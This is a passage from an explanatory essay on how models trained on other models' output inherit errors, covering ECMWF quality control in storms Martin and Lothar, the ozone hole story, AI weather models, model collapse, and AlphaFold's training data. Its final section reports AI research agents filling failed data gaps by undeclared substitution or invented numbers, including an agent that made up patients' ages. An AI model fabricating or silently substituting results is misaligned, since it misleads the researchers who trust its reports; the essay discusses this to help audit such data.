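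On 27 December 1999, a violent storm called Martin reached the French coast. ECMWF's forecast had made it too weak and put it in the wrong place. ECMWF's system at the time rejected surface pressure readings that differed from the forecast by more than about 6 hPa. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) shows that in ERA-Interim this automatic check rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. A manual analysis found that all the French readings were correct. The reanalysis put the centre too far east, and the rejected readings could have corrected its position.

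The same thing had happened a day earlier with a storm called Lothar. ERA-Interim placed it well but made it too weak, again after rejecting the lowest readings.

Rejection also distorts the statistics that centres use to set their limits. If the gaps between correct readings and forecasts have a spread of 3.0 hPa, and a centre rejects any reading whose gap exceeds two spreads, or 6.0 hPa, it removes about 5% of correct readings. The remaining gaps have a spread of only 2.6 hPa. If the centre then updates its limit to twice the new spread, it rejects more readings, and the spread shrinks again. Each update makes the forecast look more accurate, until the limit settles at about 4.4 hPa, where the check discards about 15% of correct readings.

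ECMWF's actual limits were typically around five spreads, so this effect would have been negligible in ordinary weather, but it matters in storms like Martin.

ECMWF's remedy, adopted on 8 September 2009, lowers a suspect reading's weight gradually instead of cutting it to zero. A reading counts in full if its gap is within a threshold. Beyond that, its weight is the threshold divided by its gap. If the threshold is one spread, a reading six spreads away keeps a sixth of its weight. This allowed ECMWF to relax the outright rejection limit from about 5 spreads to about 15.

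The gradual method helps most when several stations agree. Each station pulls the analysis a little towards the readings, which narrows the gaps between the readings and the analysis and so raises the readings' weights. A single faulty barometer has no other stations to reinforce it in this way.

Tavolato and Isaksen reran the storm with this method and the same model as ERA-Interim. Every pressure station on their map kept at least 16% of its weight. The rerun placed the storm's centre further west, in good agreement with the readings, and made the storm deeper. The analysis of Lothar improved less, partly because the grid was too coarse for so small a storm. Over three months in 2008, the change made forecasts slightly better in the northern hemisphere and no different in the southern. Most of the benefit comes in rare storms, so the average score shows little of it. ERA5 uses a 2016 version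 of the forecasting system, so it should include the change.

### What happened with the ozone hole

A famous story seems to describe the same mistake on a larger scale. In the version in the Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They found the Antarctic ozone hole in their own records only after Joe Farman's British team discovered it from the ground.

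The people who processed the data dispute this story. Richard McPeters of NASA called it a myth in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). The software flagged ozone values below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but deleted nothing. A Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick, and normal values are around 300. The limit was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983.

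There was also a technical reason. Calculating ozone from satellite readings required standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the algorithm had 21 such profiles, covering total ozone from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range.

NASA was running about nine months behind and processed the data for October 1983 in the middle of 1984. The three accounts differ on whether this was in June, July or August. The team noticed a jump in the number of flags, suspected the instrument, and then looked for ground measurements. They had data from only one Antarctic station, at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180.

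The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984, new data from the station agreed with the satellite data. The team submitted a summary for a conference that December, and Farman's paper came out in May 1985, before the conference.

Other chances to confirm the low ozone were lost. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA on 10 October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone at the British station, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. Japanese scientists had also measured low values, but they reported them at a conference where they attracted little notice. In *What did NASA know?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) concludes that the delay came mostly from poor communication between separate groups, not from too much faith in an algorithm.

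Farman said in a British Library interview, quoted in a comment under Schmidt's post, that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. The accounts conflict on that point, but they agree that NASA kept the readings, so it could reprocess them and publish the trend in 1986.

The ozone hole illustrates a risk for any audit, though it is a poor example of software discarding correct data. NASA compared a surprising satellite result with an independent measurement, as an auditor should. That measurement was faulty but its values looked normal, so the team doubted the satellite for months. Data from a British and a Japanese station would have helped, but neither set was in the archive that NASA used.

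### Training models on the output of other models

AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, and where ERA5 has few observations, they learn mostly from the physical model behind it. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte et al., 2026) calls this a "model-of-a-model" dependency and cites several regional studies of ERA5's errors. In the Amazon, for example, ERA5 uses fixed maps of land use, so it misses the effects of deforestation and understates climate trends compared with ground stations. Reanalyses also show parts of the Amazon drying in a way that observational records do not.

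Mozaffari and colleagues do not measure how much of these errors AI models inherit, but the models probably do inherit them, since they are trained only to reproduce ERA5. They also suggest, less convincingly, that training gives priority to well-observed regions because those regions dominate the error that the network tries to reduce. ERA5 has a value in every cell, however, and the usual error measure weights cells by area, so a square kilometre of the Congo basin counts as much as one in France. The problem in the Congo is that the ERA5 data the network learns to match are worse there.

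Networks can also add errors of their own. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared two AI weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, with ERA5 over land for the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Both had learned from earlier years, centred on the late 1990s. Both were too cold:

| Model | Two days ahead | Nine days ahead | Hottest tenth of temperatures, nine days ahead |
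|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 K | −0.45 K | −0.91 K |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 K | −0.07 K | −0.34 K |

Their winters resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. ACE2, an AI climate model, had a similar bias of −0.35 K for 1996 to 2010, years that its developers had kept out of its training, even though it takes carbon dioxide levels as an input. Assuming that the weather in nine days will be the same as today's gave a more accurate average winter temperature.

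Landsberg and Barnes attribute the bias to older, colder years in the training data, so it did not come from the models training on their own output. The bias would become a loop if someone used such a model to fill gaps in recent records and then trained a successor on them. If a model that runs 0.35 K too cold supplied half the values for recent winters, those winters would look about 0.18 K too cold in the new training data. The successor would be trained on data that understated the warming, and the older years would bias it further towards cold.

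The study also shows that a test against ERA5 in new years can still reveal errors that the network itself added.

ERA6, ERA5's successor, will itself contain a learned correction. It corrects the model's stratospheric temperature bias in two ways. One is weak-constraint 4D-Var, a version of the assimilation method that estimates the model's error along with the weather. It needs plenty of reliable stratospheric data, which radio occultation has supplied in quantity only since 2006. For the years before 2007, Hersbach and colleagues list a neural network as the correction instead.

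They give no details of how ECMWF trained the network. If it was trained on the corrections of recent years, its corrections for 1985 rely on the model's bias having depended on the weather in the same way then as now. That seems plausible for a fault in the model's physics, but less so for errors linked to volcanic particles or ozone, both of which have changed greatly. Balloons reach only to about 20 hPa, roughly 26 km up, so they can test little of the region that matters. The years with the fewest anchoring observations depend on the network, and the next generation of AI models will presumably be trained on data from those years.

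### Repeated training on generated data

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models trained on the output of earlier language models got worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the error stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

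A simple average shows why both can be right. Suppose readings from 100 rain gauges have a standard deviation of 10 mm, so their average has a standard error of 1.0 mm. A model learns that average and generates 100 synthetic readings with the same standard deviation. Each later model learns only from the previous model's readings and generates 100 more. Each step adds an independent error of 1.0 mm, so the tenth model's average has a standard error of √10 mm, or about 3.2 mm.

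Now suppose each generation learns from the original readings plus all the synthetic ones so far. In the tenth generation, the newest batch is a tenth of the data, so its error is weighted by a tenth. The variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55, and the standard error is 1.24 mm. The standard error never exceeds 1.28 mm, however many generations follow.

This is still worse than the 1.0 mm from the gauges alone. It also looks much better than it is, because treating the 1,000 readings as independent would give a standard error of 0.32 mm. Counting one observation several times creates the same false precision.

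The reassuring result covers random error only. Suppose each model also generates values that are 0.5 mm too wet on average:

| Training data for each generation | Bias in generation 10 | Bias in generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 4.5 mm | 49.5 mm |
| Original readings plus all output so far | 1.0 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Half the weight always on the original readings | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |

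Keeping the original readings slows the growth of the bias but does not stop it, because they make up a shrinking share of the data. The bias stops growing only if the original readings keep a fixed share of the weight, *w*. It then settles at 0.5 × (1 − *w*) / *w* mm, which is 0.5 mm when *w* is 0.5 and 4.5 mm when *w* is 0.1. Anchor observations serve the same purpose in data assimilation.

Feedback loops lose rare events more easily than they distort averages. If one storm in a hundred is extreme, a sample of 100 storms has a 37% chance of containing no extreme ones. A model that reproduces only what it learned from a sample without extreme storms will never generate one, and neither will later models trained only on its output. If each generation trains only on 100 storms produced by the previous one, the chance that extreme storms have vanished after ten generations is above 80%.

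In a closer test from weather research, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025, *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*) combined a simple physical model of the atmosphere, with a grid of about 300 km, with a machine-learning part. They treated ERA5 as the true atmosphere and added random errors to it to create artificial observations at about 11% of the grid points. This let them measure the real error of every analysis, which nobody can do for the actual atmosphere.

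They trained the hybrid on three datasets covering 1981 to 2009, then used it to assimilate observations for 2011. The table gives the change in analysis error relative to the physical model alone.

| Training data | Temperature near the ground | Humidity near the ground | Temperature about 12 km up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (ERA5) | −46.3% | −48.5% | −35.3% |
| Analyses made with the physical model | +2.4% | −0.1% | −17.9% |
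| Analyses made with the hybrid from the row above | +13.5% | +8.3% | −19.9% |

Retraining the hybrid model on its own analyses made it worse near the ground and slightly better high up, and changed little at most levels between. Retraining tended to help only where the first round of training had already clearly improved the model. Near the ground, the main source of error is the physical model's simplified treatment of heat and moisture, and the hybrid learned from analyses that contained those errors.

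This is much milder than the collapse of the language models, perhaps because each round used the observations again, so measurements kept some weight in the training data, and because there were only two rounds. Near-surface errors still grew, even with observations in every round.

After the first one to three days of the forecasts, though, the hybrids trained on imperfect analyses tended to improve on the physical model's accuracy more than the hybrid trained on the truth did. Elliott and colleagues found that part of this gain came from the forecasts gradually losing variation across the map. A smoother forecast avoids large misses and so scores better on average error, even if it contains fewer storms. A developer who looked only at the ten-day scores would have approved the retraining.

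### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to give more weight to anchors. In the earlier example, the analysis would need an anchor weight of 0.28 instead of 0.10 to reduce its bias from 0.86 to 0.60 K, the bias it would have if the satellites were truly unbiased. A centre can justify that weight only if the anchor data are accurate or numerous enough, which means more balloons and radio occultation satellites, or more work on old records. Fowler and colleagues suggest correcting the biases of aircraft readings before assimilation, so that the readings could also serve as anchors.

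Anchors also introduce their own errors. In Eyre's equations, if the model has no bias, the whole system takes on the anchors' bias, and the corrected satellite data agree with it. A centre therefore needs at least two kinds of anchor that share no processing, and should investigate any steady gap between them as a fault. The South Pole readings of 1983 show how much harm relying on a single reference can do. Giving anchors too little influence also causes errors, as in the ERA5 years that were too cold and that ECMWF corrected in ERA5.1.

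The second remedy is an archive that no model can alter, which should keep every reading as the instrument delivered it, including rejected ones, and store corrections separately. Storage is cheap compared with the satellites. Staff cost more, because flags are useful only if someone reads them. Farman complained that agencies would spend millions of dollars launching an instrument and not pay one salary for someone to look at the results. A monthly count of rejected readings by region and instrument would be an inexpensive way to start. In 1984, a sudden rise in flagged readings was NASA's first sign of the ozone hole.

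Part of the archive should stay sealed, out of every assimilation and every training set. This makes the product a little less accurate, and the sealed readings become a less independent test with repeated use. Suppose a team scores 20 equally good versions of a model on the sealed readings, and the scores have a random error of 0.1 K. The best-scoring version will look about 0.19 K better than it is, by chance. If the team publishes that score and builds the next model from that version, the sealed readings have influenced the training. Teams should choose between versions on other data and open the sealed readings once per release.

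Lineage checks take little computing but depend on good records. Before training, someone traces every dataset back to instruments or to a model. Suppose a regional temperature map uses VillageFill 2.1, the invented gap-filling model from an earlier section, for villages without thermometers. The team building VillageFill 3.0 downloads the map as training data. Because the lineage record lists version 2.1, the team can give the filled cells no weight as training targets. This may leave little training data for the regions with the fewest thermometers.

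If a dataset's origin is not recorded, known faults can help trace it. A dataset whose lower stratosphere turns cold in January 2000 and recovers in 2006 almost certainly derives from ERA5. The absence of this fault is much weaker evidence against such an origin, because later processing may have removed it.

The last remedy is to run the system again without the suspect input. In the simple case, leaving out the corrected satellites would not change the average temperature, which would show that they were not constraining it. Leaving out the anchors would raise it by 0.14 K, towards the model. Dee describes a real example from the preparation of ERA-40, when ECMWF left out one satellite record for three months at the start of 1995. The average correction that observations made to the forecast jumped by about 0.5 K, because the model had a persistent warm bias roughly 40 km up and the satellite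 data had been limiting it.

Centres do only a few such runs because each takes so much computing. ERA5 was reported to process six to nine days of weather per day of computing, and at that rate a one-year test takes six to nine weeks. The test also has to be long enough for the satellite corrections to settle, and its results should be scored against anchors or sealed observations, because the analyses are biased towards the data that went into them. If the suspect data were in a neural network's training set, the test requires retraining the network. For a large model, that may be feasible only once per generation, so it makes sense to save it for the input with the longest chain of models behind it.

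## Applying the same steps to predicted protein structures

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive of experimentally measured three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, much as AI weather models learned from ERA5. There are now about a thousand predicted structures for every measured one. Structural biologists have argued for decades about how to keep the two apart, so their field is a good test of whether the lessons from climate science apply elsewhere.

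### How scientists measure a structure and how AlphaFold predicts one

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each link in the chain, called a residue, has a side chain that sticks out from the backbone.

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record thousands of spots, called reflections. From these they calculate a map of electron density and fit atoms into it. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude of a wave. The map also requires the wave's phase, its shift relative to the other waves, and the detector doesn't record that. One common solution, molecular replacement, takes the phases from a known, similar structure. The first map therefore combines measured amplitudes with phases calculated from a model. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers instead freeze many copies of a molecule in thin ice,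 take very noisy images of them, and align and average the images.

AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, the residues there are probably close in the folded protein. A neural network trained on PDB structures uses such clues to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report about one minute of computing for a protein of 384 residues. They entered AlphaFold in a 2020 contest that used unpublished structures. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

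Experimentally determined structures cover only 17% of the residues in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

### Separate archives, shared search results

The PDB used to accept purely theoretical models, but moved them out of its main archive in July 2002, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner. In November 2005, experimenters and modellers held a workshop to agree on a policy. In *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules*, Berman, Burley and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that there is no sharp line between models and experimental structures, since every experimental structure is "a model, albeit a model based on structural measurement". The workshop recommended that the PDB accept only coordinates "substantially determined"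 by experiment. The wwPDB, the international partnership that runs the archive, adopted this rule from 15 October 2006 (*2006 News*, wwPDB, 2006).

The rule is based on how much the experiment contributed, so a structure can qualify even if a model supplied part of it. The workshop explicitly included structures that researchers made by fitting modelled parts into cryo-electron microscopy maps.

It also asked for a public archive of predictions, with a permanent identifier, a description of the method and an accuracy estimate for each model, if possible down to single atoms. ModelArchive now stores models that are not based on experimental data, and the AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions. But people want to search predictions and experimental structures together. RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models and RCSB.org* explains how the site shows about a million predictions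 beside its experimental structures. A dark blue flask marks an experiment, a cyan computer marks a prediction, and a switch includes or excludes predictions from a search. Each prediction's identifier also starts with a code for its source, such as AF for the AlphaFold database. This code is probably the most useful label, because the identifier stays with a structure copied into a spreadsheet.

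Versions are harder to label. The AlphaFold database took its sequences from UniProt, a protein sequence database, in April 2021. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of the AlphaFold database's 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3%, conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 release. Version 6 of the AlphaFold database follows UniProt's changes, but according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, about 175 million entries have the new version number and still use the atomic coordinates from version 4. Readers of a study that cites "version 6" may therefore think the predictions are newer than they are.

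The database also sorts predictions by confidence. In March 2026, EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* announced that 1.7 million high-confidence predictions for pairs of identical proteins had been added. Another 18 million with lower confidence were to be available only as a list and a bulk download. This protects casual users, but anyone who calculates statistics from the searchable entries will be using a sample selected by AlphaFold's own confidence.

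### What a confidence score says about error

AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match those in the real structure. By convention, scores above 90 are very high, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low and below 50 very low.

*Fold or flop*, a study of predictions for whole organisms, points out that the score describes only the local shape. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold predicts each half correctly but bends the hinge 10° too far. Every residue away from the hinge could score above 90, yet atoms 50 Å from the hinge would be almost 9 Å out of place. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, for the relative positions of distant residues.

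The scores are informative. Jumper and colleagues compared them with the actual accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains from structures released after their training data ended. The correlation was 0.76, with almost no overall bias. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured the errors in ångströms against recent crystal structures. As a baseline, they used 926 pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

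| | Median error of backbone atoms | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The errors have very long tails. If they followed a normal distribution in each direction, a median error of 0.6 Å would mean that only about one atom in 120,000 was more than 2 Å off, but one in ten was. An analyst who turned the median into a standard deviation and used it in the assimilation formula would give some badly misplaced atoms far too much weight.

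Part of the 10% reflects a difference in what the two numbers measure. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each whole prediction over the measured structure, so a residue in a misplaced half of the protein counted as an error even if its surroundings were right. When they smoothly bent the predictions to remove large-scale distortion, the median backbone difference fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The same treatment reduced the difference between the pairs of crystals from 0.6 to 0.4 Å. Most of the excess backbone error in the predictions was therefore large-scale distortion.

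The side chains were less accurate. In residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed clearly from the deposited structure, and 7% were incompatible with the experimental data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Residues that the original publications named as important were as likely to be wrong as the rest.

The study also compared the predictions with 102 electron density maps. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures. The deposited structures had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same diffraction data used for the maps. However, Terwilliger and colleagues calculated the maps using AlphaFold predictions and no information from the deposited structures, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

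An error of 1.1 Å makes little difference when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 to 3 Å, but it could spoil a calculation of how a drug fits into a pocket.

The error rates may also not hold for other proteins. In this sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. An analyst can use prediction-powered inference to correct an average over many predicted structures with measured ones. But the measured proteins are mostly those that scientists managed to crystallise or image, which may be easier to predict than others.

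Newer systems predict more kinds of molecule, but their accuracy is very uneven. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, reports results on FoldBench, a benchmark of structures published after 13 January 2023 that have little similarity to the training data. For single proteins, AlphaFold 3 and SeedFold both score about 0.88 to 0.89 out of 1 on local accuracy. AlphaFold 3 succeeds in predicting how an antibody attaches to its target in 48% of cases, and SeedFold in 53%.

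*Structural and Biophysical Profiling of HLA Class II Mismatches Using AlphaFold 3* (October 2026) found that predictions for 13 immune-system proteins had an average backbone error of only 0.56 Å. Predictions with higher confidence tended to have lower error (correlation −0.56), but 13 proteins is a small sample. Structures of such well-studied proteins were probably in AlphaFold 3's training data, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar proteins.

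Confidence thresholds may not carry over between AlphaFold versions. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* warns that AlphaFold 3 may give higher scores to some regions that AlphaFold 2 scored low, and may predict folded structure where there is none. A laboratory that has checked a pLDDT cut-off of 70 on AlphaFold 2 should check it again on AlphaFold 3.

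### When a measured structure contains a prediction

Crystallographers now often use AlphaFold for molecular replacement. According to the review *AlphaFold two years on*, Terwilliger and colleagues found that this worked for 208 of 215 recent structures that other teams had solved by measuring the phases, usually a sign of a difficult case. AlphaFold can also supply missing measurements in nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that works out a structure partly from distances between atoms. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* describes how to take these distances from a prediction and use them in the calculation. A structure calculated this way is not an independent test of AlphaFold.

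In crystallography, the most widely used safeguard is the free R-factor, which Axel Brünger introduced in 1992. The ordinary R-factor compares the amplitudes measured from the crystal with those calculated from the fitted atoms:

R = sum of |observed − calculated| / sum of observed

If three reflections have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 90, 70 and 36, then R is (10 + 10 + 4) / 200 = 0.12. A random arrangement of the atoms would give an R of about 0.59.

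A low R-factor can come from overfitting. A protein of 300 residues has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. The researcher fits four numbers for each atom, three for its position and one for how much it moves, or about 9,600 in total. At a resolution of 2.8 Å, a typical crystal of this protein gives only about 7,500 distinct reflections. Rules about bond lengths and angles help limit overfitting, but a partly wrong model can still fit the data well.

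Researchers therefore set aside about 5 to 10% of the reflections at the start and never use them to adjust the atoms. R calculated on these is the free R-factor. A model with an R of 0.19 on the fitted reflections and 0.38 on the withheld ones is probably seriously wrong. Of their 215 automatically solved structures, Terwilliger and colleagues kept as a reference only the 102 with a free R of 0.30 or lower.

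Withholding data does less harm here than in a reanalysis. Every reflection depends on every atom in the crystal, so removing 5% of the reflections makes the whole map slightly worse but leaves no gap in it. Withholding a weather station can leave a district without observations.

For the same reason, the free R-factor cannot locate an error. One wrong side chain among 300 would probably change the R-factor by a few thousandths, while a value based on 375 withheld reflections varies by around 0.01 by chance. To check a side chain, a crystallographer can delete it from the model, recalculate the phases and the map, and see whether density for it reappears.

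The data can correct a prediction even when the prediction supplied the starting phases. In PDB entry 7vgm, AlphaFold misplaced the side chain of residue 32 by almost 4 Å. The average density was 0.1 at the predicted position and 2.8 at the position in the deposited structure, in units of the typical variation across the map.

A free R-factor can still be misleadingly low. AlphaFold may have learned from an earlier structure fitted to the reflections now held back, or a team may try many models and publish the one with the lowest free R. Nobody can check for either problem without the measurements. Jiang, Abola and Sussman (1999), in *Deposition of Structure Factors at the Protein Data Bank*, argued that rigorous validation needs the measured amplitudes as well as the atomic coordinates. Depositing both is the structural biologist's equivalent of keeping the raw observations with the analysis.

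### How noise can reproduce a reference image

Cryo-electron microscopy has a different weakness. Its images are so noisy that software often aligns them by comparing each with a reference image, such as a picture of a known or predicted structure. Even if the images contain no molecule, the average of the aligned images can look like the reference. Researchers call this "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration that used a picture of Einstein as the reference.

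*Einstein from Noise* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps. The software finds the shift at which each noise image best matches the reference, applies that shift, and averages the shifted images.

Suppose the reference has 1,000 pixels and the software tries 1,000 shifts for each image. At each shift, pure noise matches the reference slightly well or slightly badly by chance. If the typical size of this chance match is 1 unit, the best of the 1,000 is about 3.2 units on average. Averaging many images does not reduce this match, because the software chose every shift to make it positive. The rest of the noise is as often positive as negative, so averaging shrinks it.

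| Noise images averaged | Correlation of the average with the reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

The figures assume a reference that looks unrelated to shifted copies of itself. With real references, the average resembles the reference less exactly.

More data make the false result look more convincing. Splitting the images into two halves and comparing the averages doesn't help if both halves used the same reference. In this example, the averages of two halves of 5,000 images would have a correlation of about 0.98, although no image contains a molecule.

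Real data contain some signal, but it may be too weak to change the result much. Yin and Ling (2026) studied a simplified version of the problem in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*. They found that, under certain conditions, a weak signal changes the average result only in proportion to the square of its strength, so a signal half as strong has a quarter of the effect.

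The same bias can arise before alignment, when software searches large images for patches that seem to contain a molecule. *Structure from Noise* (2025) used templates to search images of pure noise and again obtained structure that came from the templates. This resembles the rejection of storm readings that disagreed with the forecast, since in both cases a model is used to select the data.

A common precaution is to blur the reference so that it contains only the rough outline of the molecule. Any fine detail that then appears in the average cannot have come from the reference. Using an AlphaFold prediction at full detail removes this safeguard.

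### Predictors that learn from predictions

Training a new model on an earlier model's output is standard practice in this field. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network on PDB structures alone, used it to predict 355,993 more, and kept the confident ones. They then trained the final network from scratch, with 75% of the examples from predictions and 25% from the PDB. This made the final network considerably more accurate.

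The gain is possible because the first network made its predictions from all the related sequences found, while the final network had to reach the same answers from a random subset of them. The final network therefore learned to make predictions from less evidence.

Later systems use far more predictions:

| System | Source of predicted structures | Share of training examples from experiments |
|---|---|---|
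| AlphaFold 2 | An earlier version of itself | 25% |
| SeedFold | AlphaFold 2 | 50% |
| RF3, as retrained in 2026 | Partly RF3 itself | 41% |

The RF3 figures come from *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026). SeedFold's training set has 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental structures in it. When SeedFold's developers removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy within single proteins fell quickly. *SimpleFold* (2025) trained its largest model on up to 8.6 million predicted structures and about 160,000 experimental ones.

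None of these systems shows model collapse, probably because a fixed share of their training examples comes from experiments. In the rainfall example from the previous section, a fixed share of 25% limits the accumulated bias to three times what each generation adds. Developers also score their systems on newly measured structures, so they would probably notice a decline.

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on another model's predictions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's new type of network tended to produce plausible, compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. An older version, AlphaFold-Multimer, usually drew these parts as long loose loops, and training the new network on its predictions greatly reduced the problem.

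Predicted structures can still be poor training data for a different task. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained four networks to choose an amino acid sequence that would fold into a given backbone. They trained one version of each network on experimental structures and another on confident AlphaFold predictions of comparable proteins. The two sets of structures differed by only about 0.2 Å on average. On experimental test structures, the versions trained on experimental data recovered 34 to 44% of the original amino acids, and those trained on predictions recovered 17 to 28%. The network that did best with experimental training data lost the most, falling from 44 to 17%.

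The angles in the predicted backbones clustered more tightly around the usual values than those in measured proteins, and the networks apparently learned to rely on this regularity. The average error of 0.2 Å did not reveal the problem, and testing on other predicted structures might have hidden it.

### Copied descriptions in sequence databases

Biologists have sequenced far more proteins than they can test in a laboratory, so software usually describes what a new protein does by copying the description of a similar one. If the first description is wrong or too specific, the copies will be as well, and later software may copy from them. If each copying step has a 90% chance of keeping a correct description correct, the chance that it is still correct after five steps is 59%.

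*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked four public databases using well-studied groups of enzymes. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* summarises the result as average error rates of 5 to 63% across six large enzyme groups in some major databases. Most errors were descriptions more specific than the evidence allowed.

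That study compared descriptions with existing knowledge, whereas *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 sequences from one enzyme class in the laboratory. Some lacked the predicted activity, and the tests confirmed four other activities among them. Extending the results to similar sequences suggested that at least 78% of the class might have the wrong description. Because this is a single, poorly studied class, the figure is weak evidence about databases as a whole.

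AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence, so a wrong description of the protein's function does not directly affect it. Such an error would affect a model that learns to predict function from these databases, and testing the model on the same databases would not reveal the errors. A lineage record that separated laboratory results from copied descriptions would let developers test on the laboratory results alone.

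### Where the comparison with reanalysis breaks down

In a reanalysis, a bias can build up from one forecast cycle to the next. AlphaFold has no such cycle and predicts each protein from sequence data, so an error in one protein does not pass into the next prediction unless someone retrains the network on the faulty structure or supplies it as a template.

The closest equivalent is the method in *Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information*. It fits a prediction to an experimental density map, gives the fitted structure back to AlphaFold as a template, and predicts again. Every round uses the same protein and the same experimental data. If the data are crystal reflections, the final result can be tested against the withheld reflections.

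Scientists can also often measure the same protein again, in a different crystal or by a different method. The 926 pairs of crystal structures show how much two good measurements differ, which gives a fair standard for judging predictions. Climate scientists cannot measure the air over the Pacific on 1 February 1985 again, so they have only the readings taken at the time.

Repeating an experiment does not always expose a wrong prediction, because a protein can have more than one shape. Cereblon, a human protein, is open on its own and closes when certain small molecules bind to it. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. A new crystal structure with the small molecule bound would seem to confirm the prediction, and only an experiment on the protein alone would show that the prediction is wrong for the unbound form.

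## Checking data produced by AI research agents

AlphaFold makes every prediction by the same method, so biologists can measure its errors on some proteins and apply the results to similar ones. An AI research agent plans a study, writes the code and runs it, so it puts together a new method for each task. Two numbers in the same table can then have different origins, and anyone weighting or auditing one first has to find out whether the agent calculated it from data at all.

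### Three ways to fill a gap

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a weather station's average maximum temperature in July, and the download fails. The agent could still produce a number in any of these ways:

| Act | What the agent does | What the number is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Declared estimate | Interpolates from neighbouring stations and marks the value as an estimate | Whatever its error allows, like any other model-generated value |
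| Undeclared substitution | Reports the readings of a station 60 km away under the first station's name | Claims about the other station, if anyone notices the swap |
| Invented result | Draws 31 random numbers around 25 °C and reports their average | Nothing |

Invented numbers can look like careful work. If a model guesses a temperature of 25 °C and generates random numbers around it with a standard deviation of 3 °C, their average will be within about 1 °C of 25 °C in 95% of cases, and their standard error will be about 0.54 °C. The average only reflects the model's initial guess, even though it has an error bar.

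In real cases, it is often hard to establish whether a declaration reached anyone. The GenoMAS agent that made up patients' ages left a note about it, yet the table still passed as usable data. A declaration protects users only if it is kept with the value it describes. If an agent admits a substitution only in a log or a code comment, users should treat it as undeclared.

### Incidents in four climate systems

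Kuznetsov and colleagues published a catalogue of 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built between 2023 and 2026. One system analyses climate-model archives, two answer questions about local climate and its risks, and one searches an archive of environmental data. The team included only incidents they could trace to a log, a code change or another record. They warn readers not to infer failure rates from the catalogue, because their records are incomplete and they chose the incidents to illustrate types of failure.

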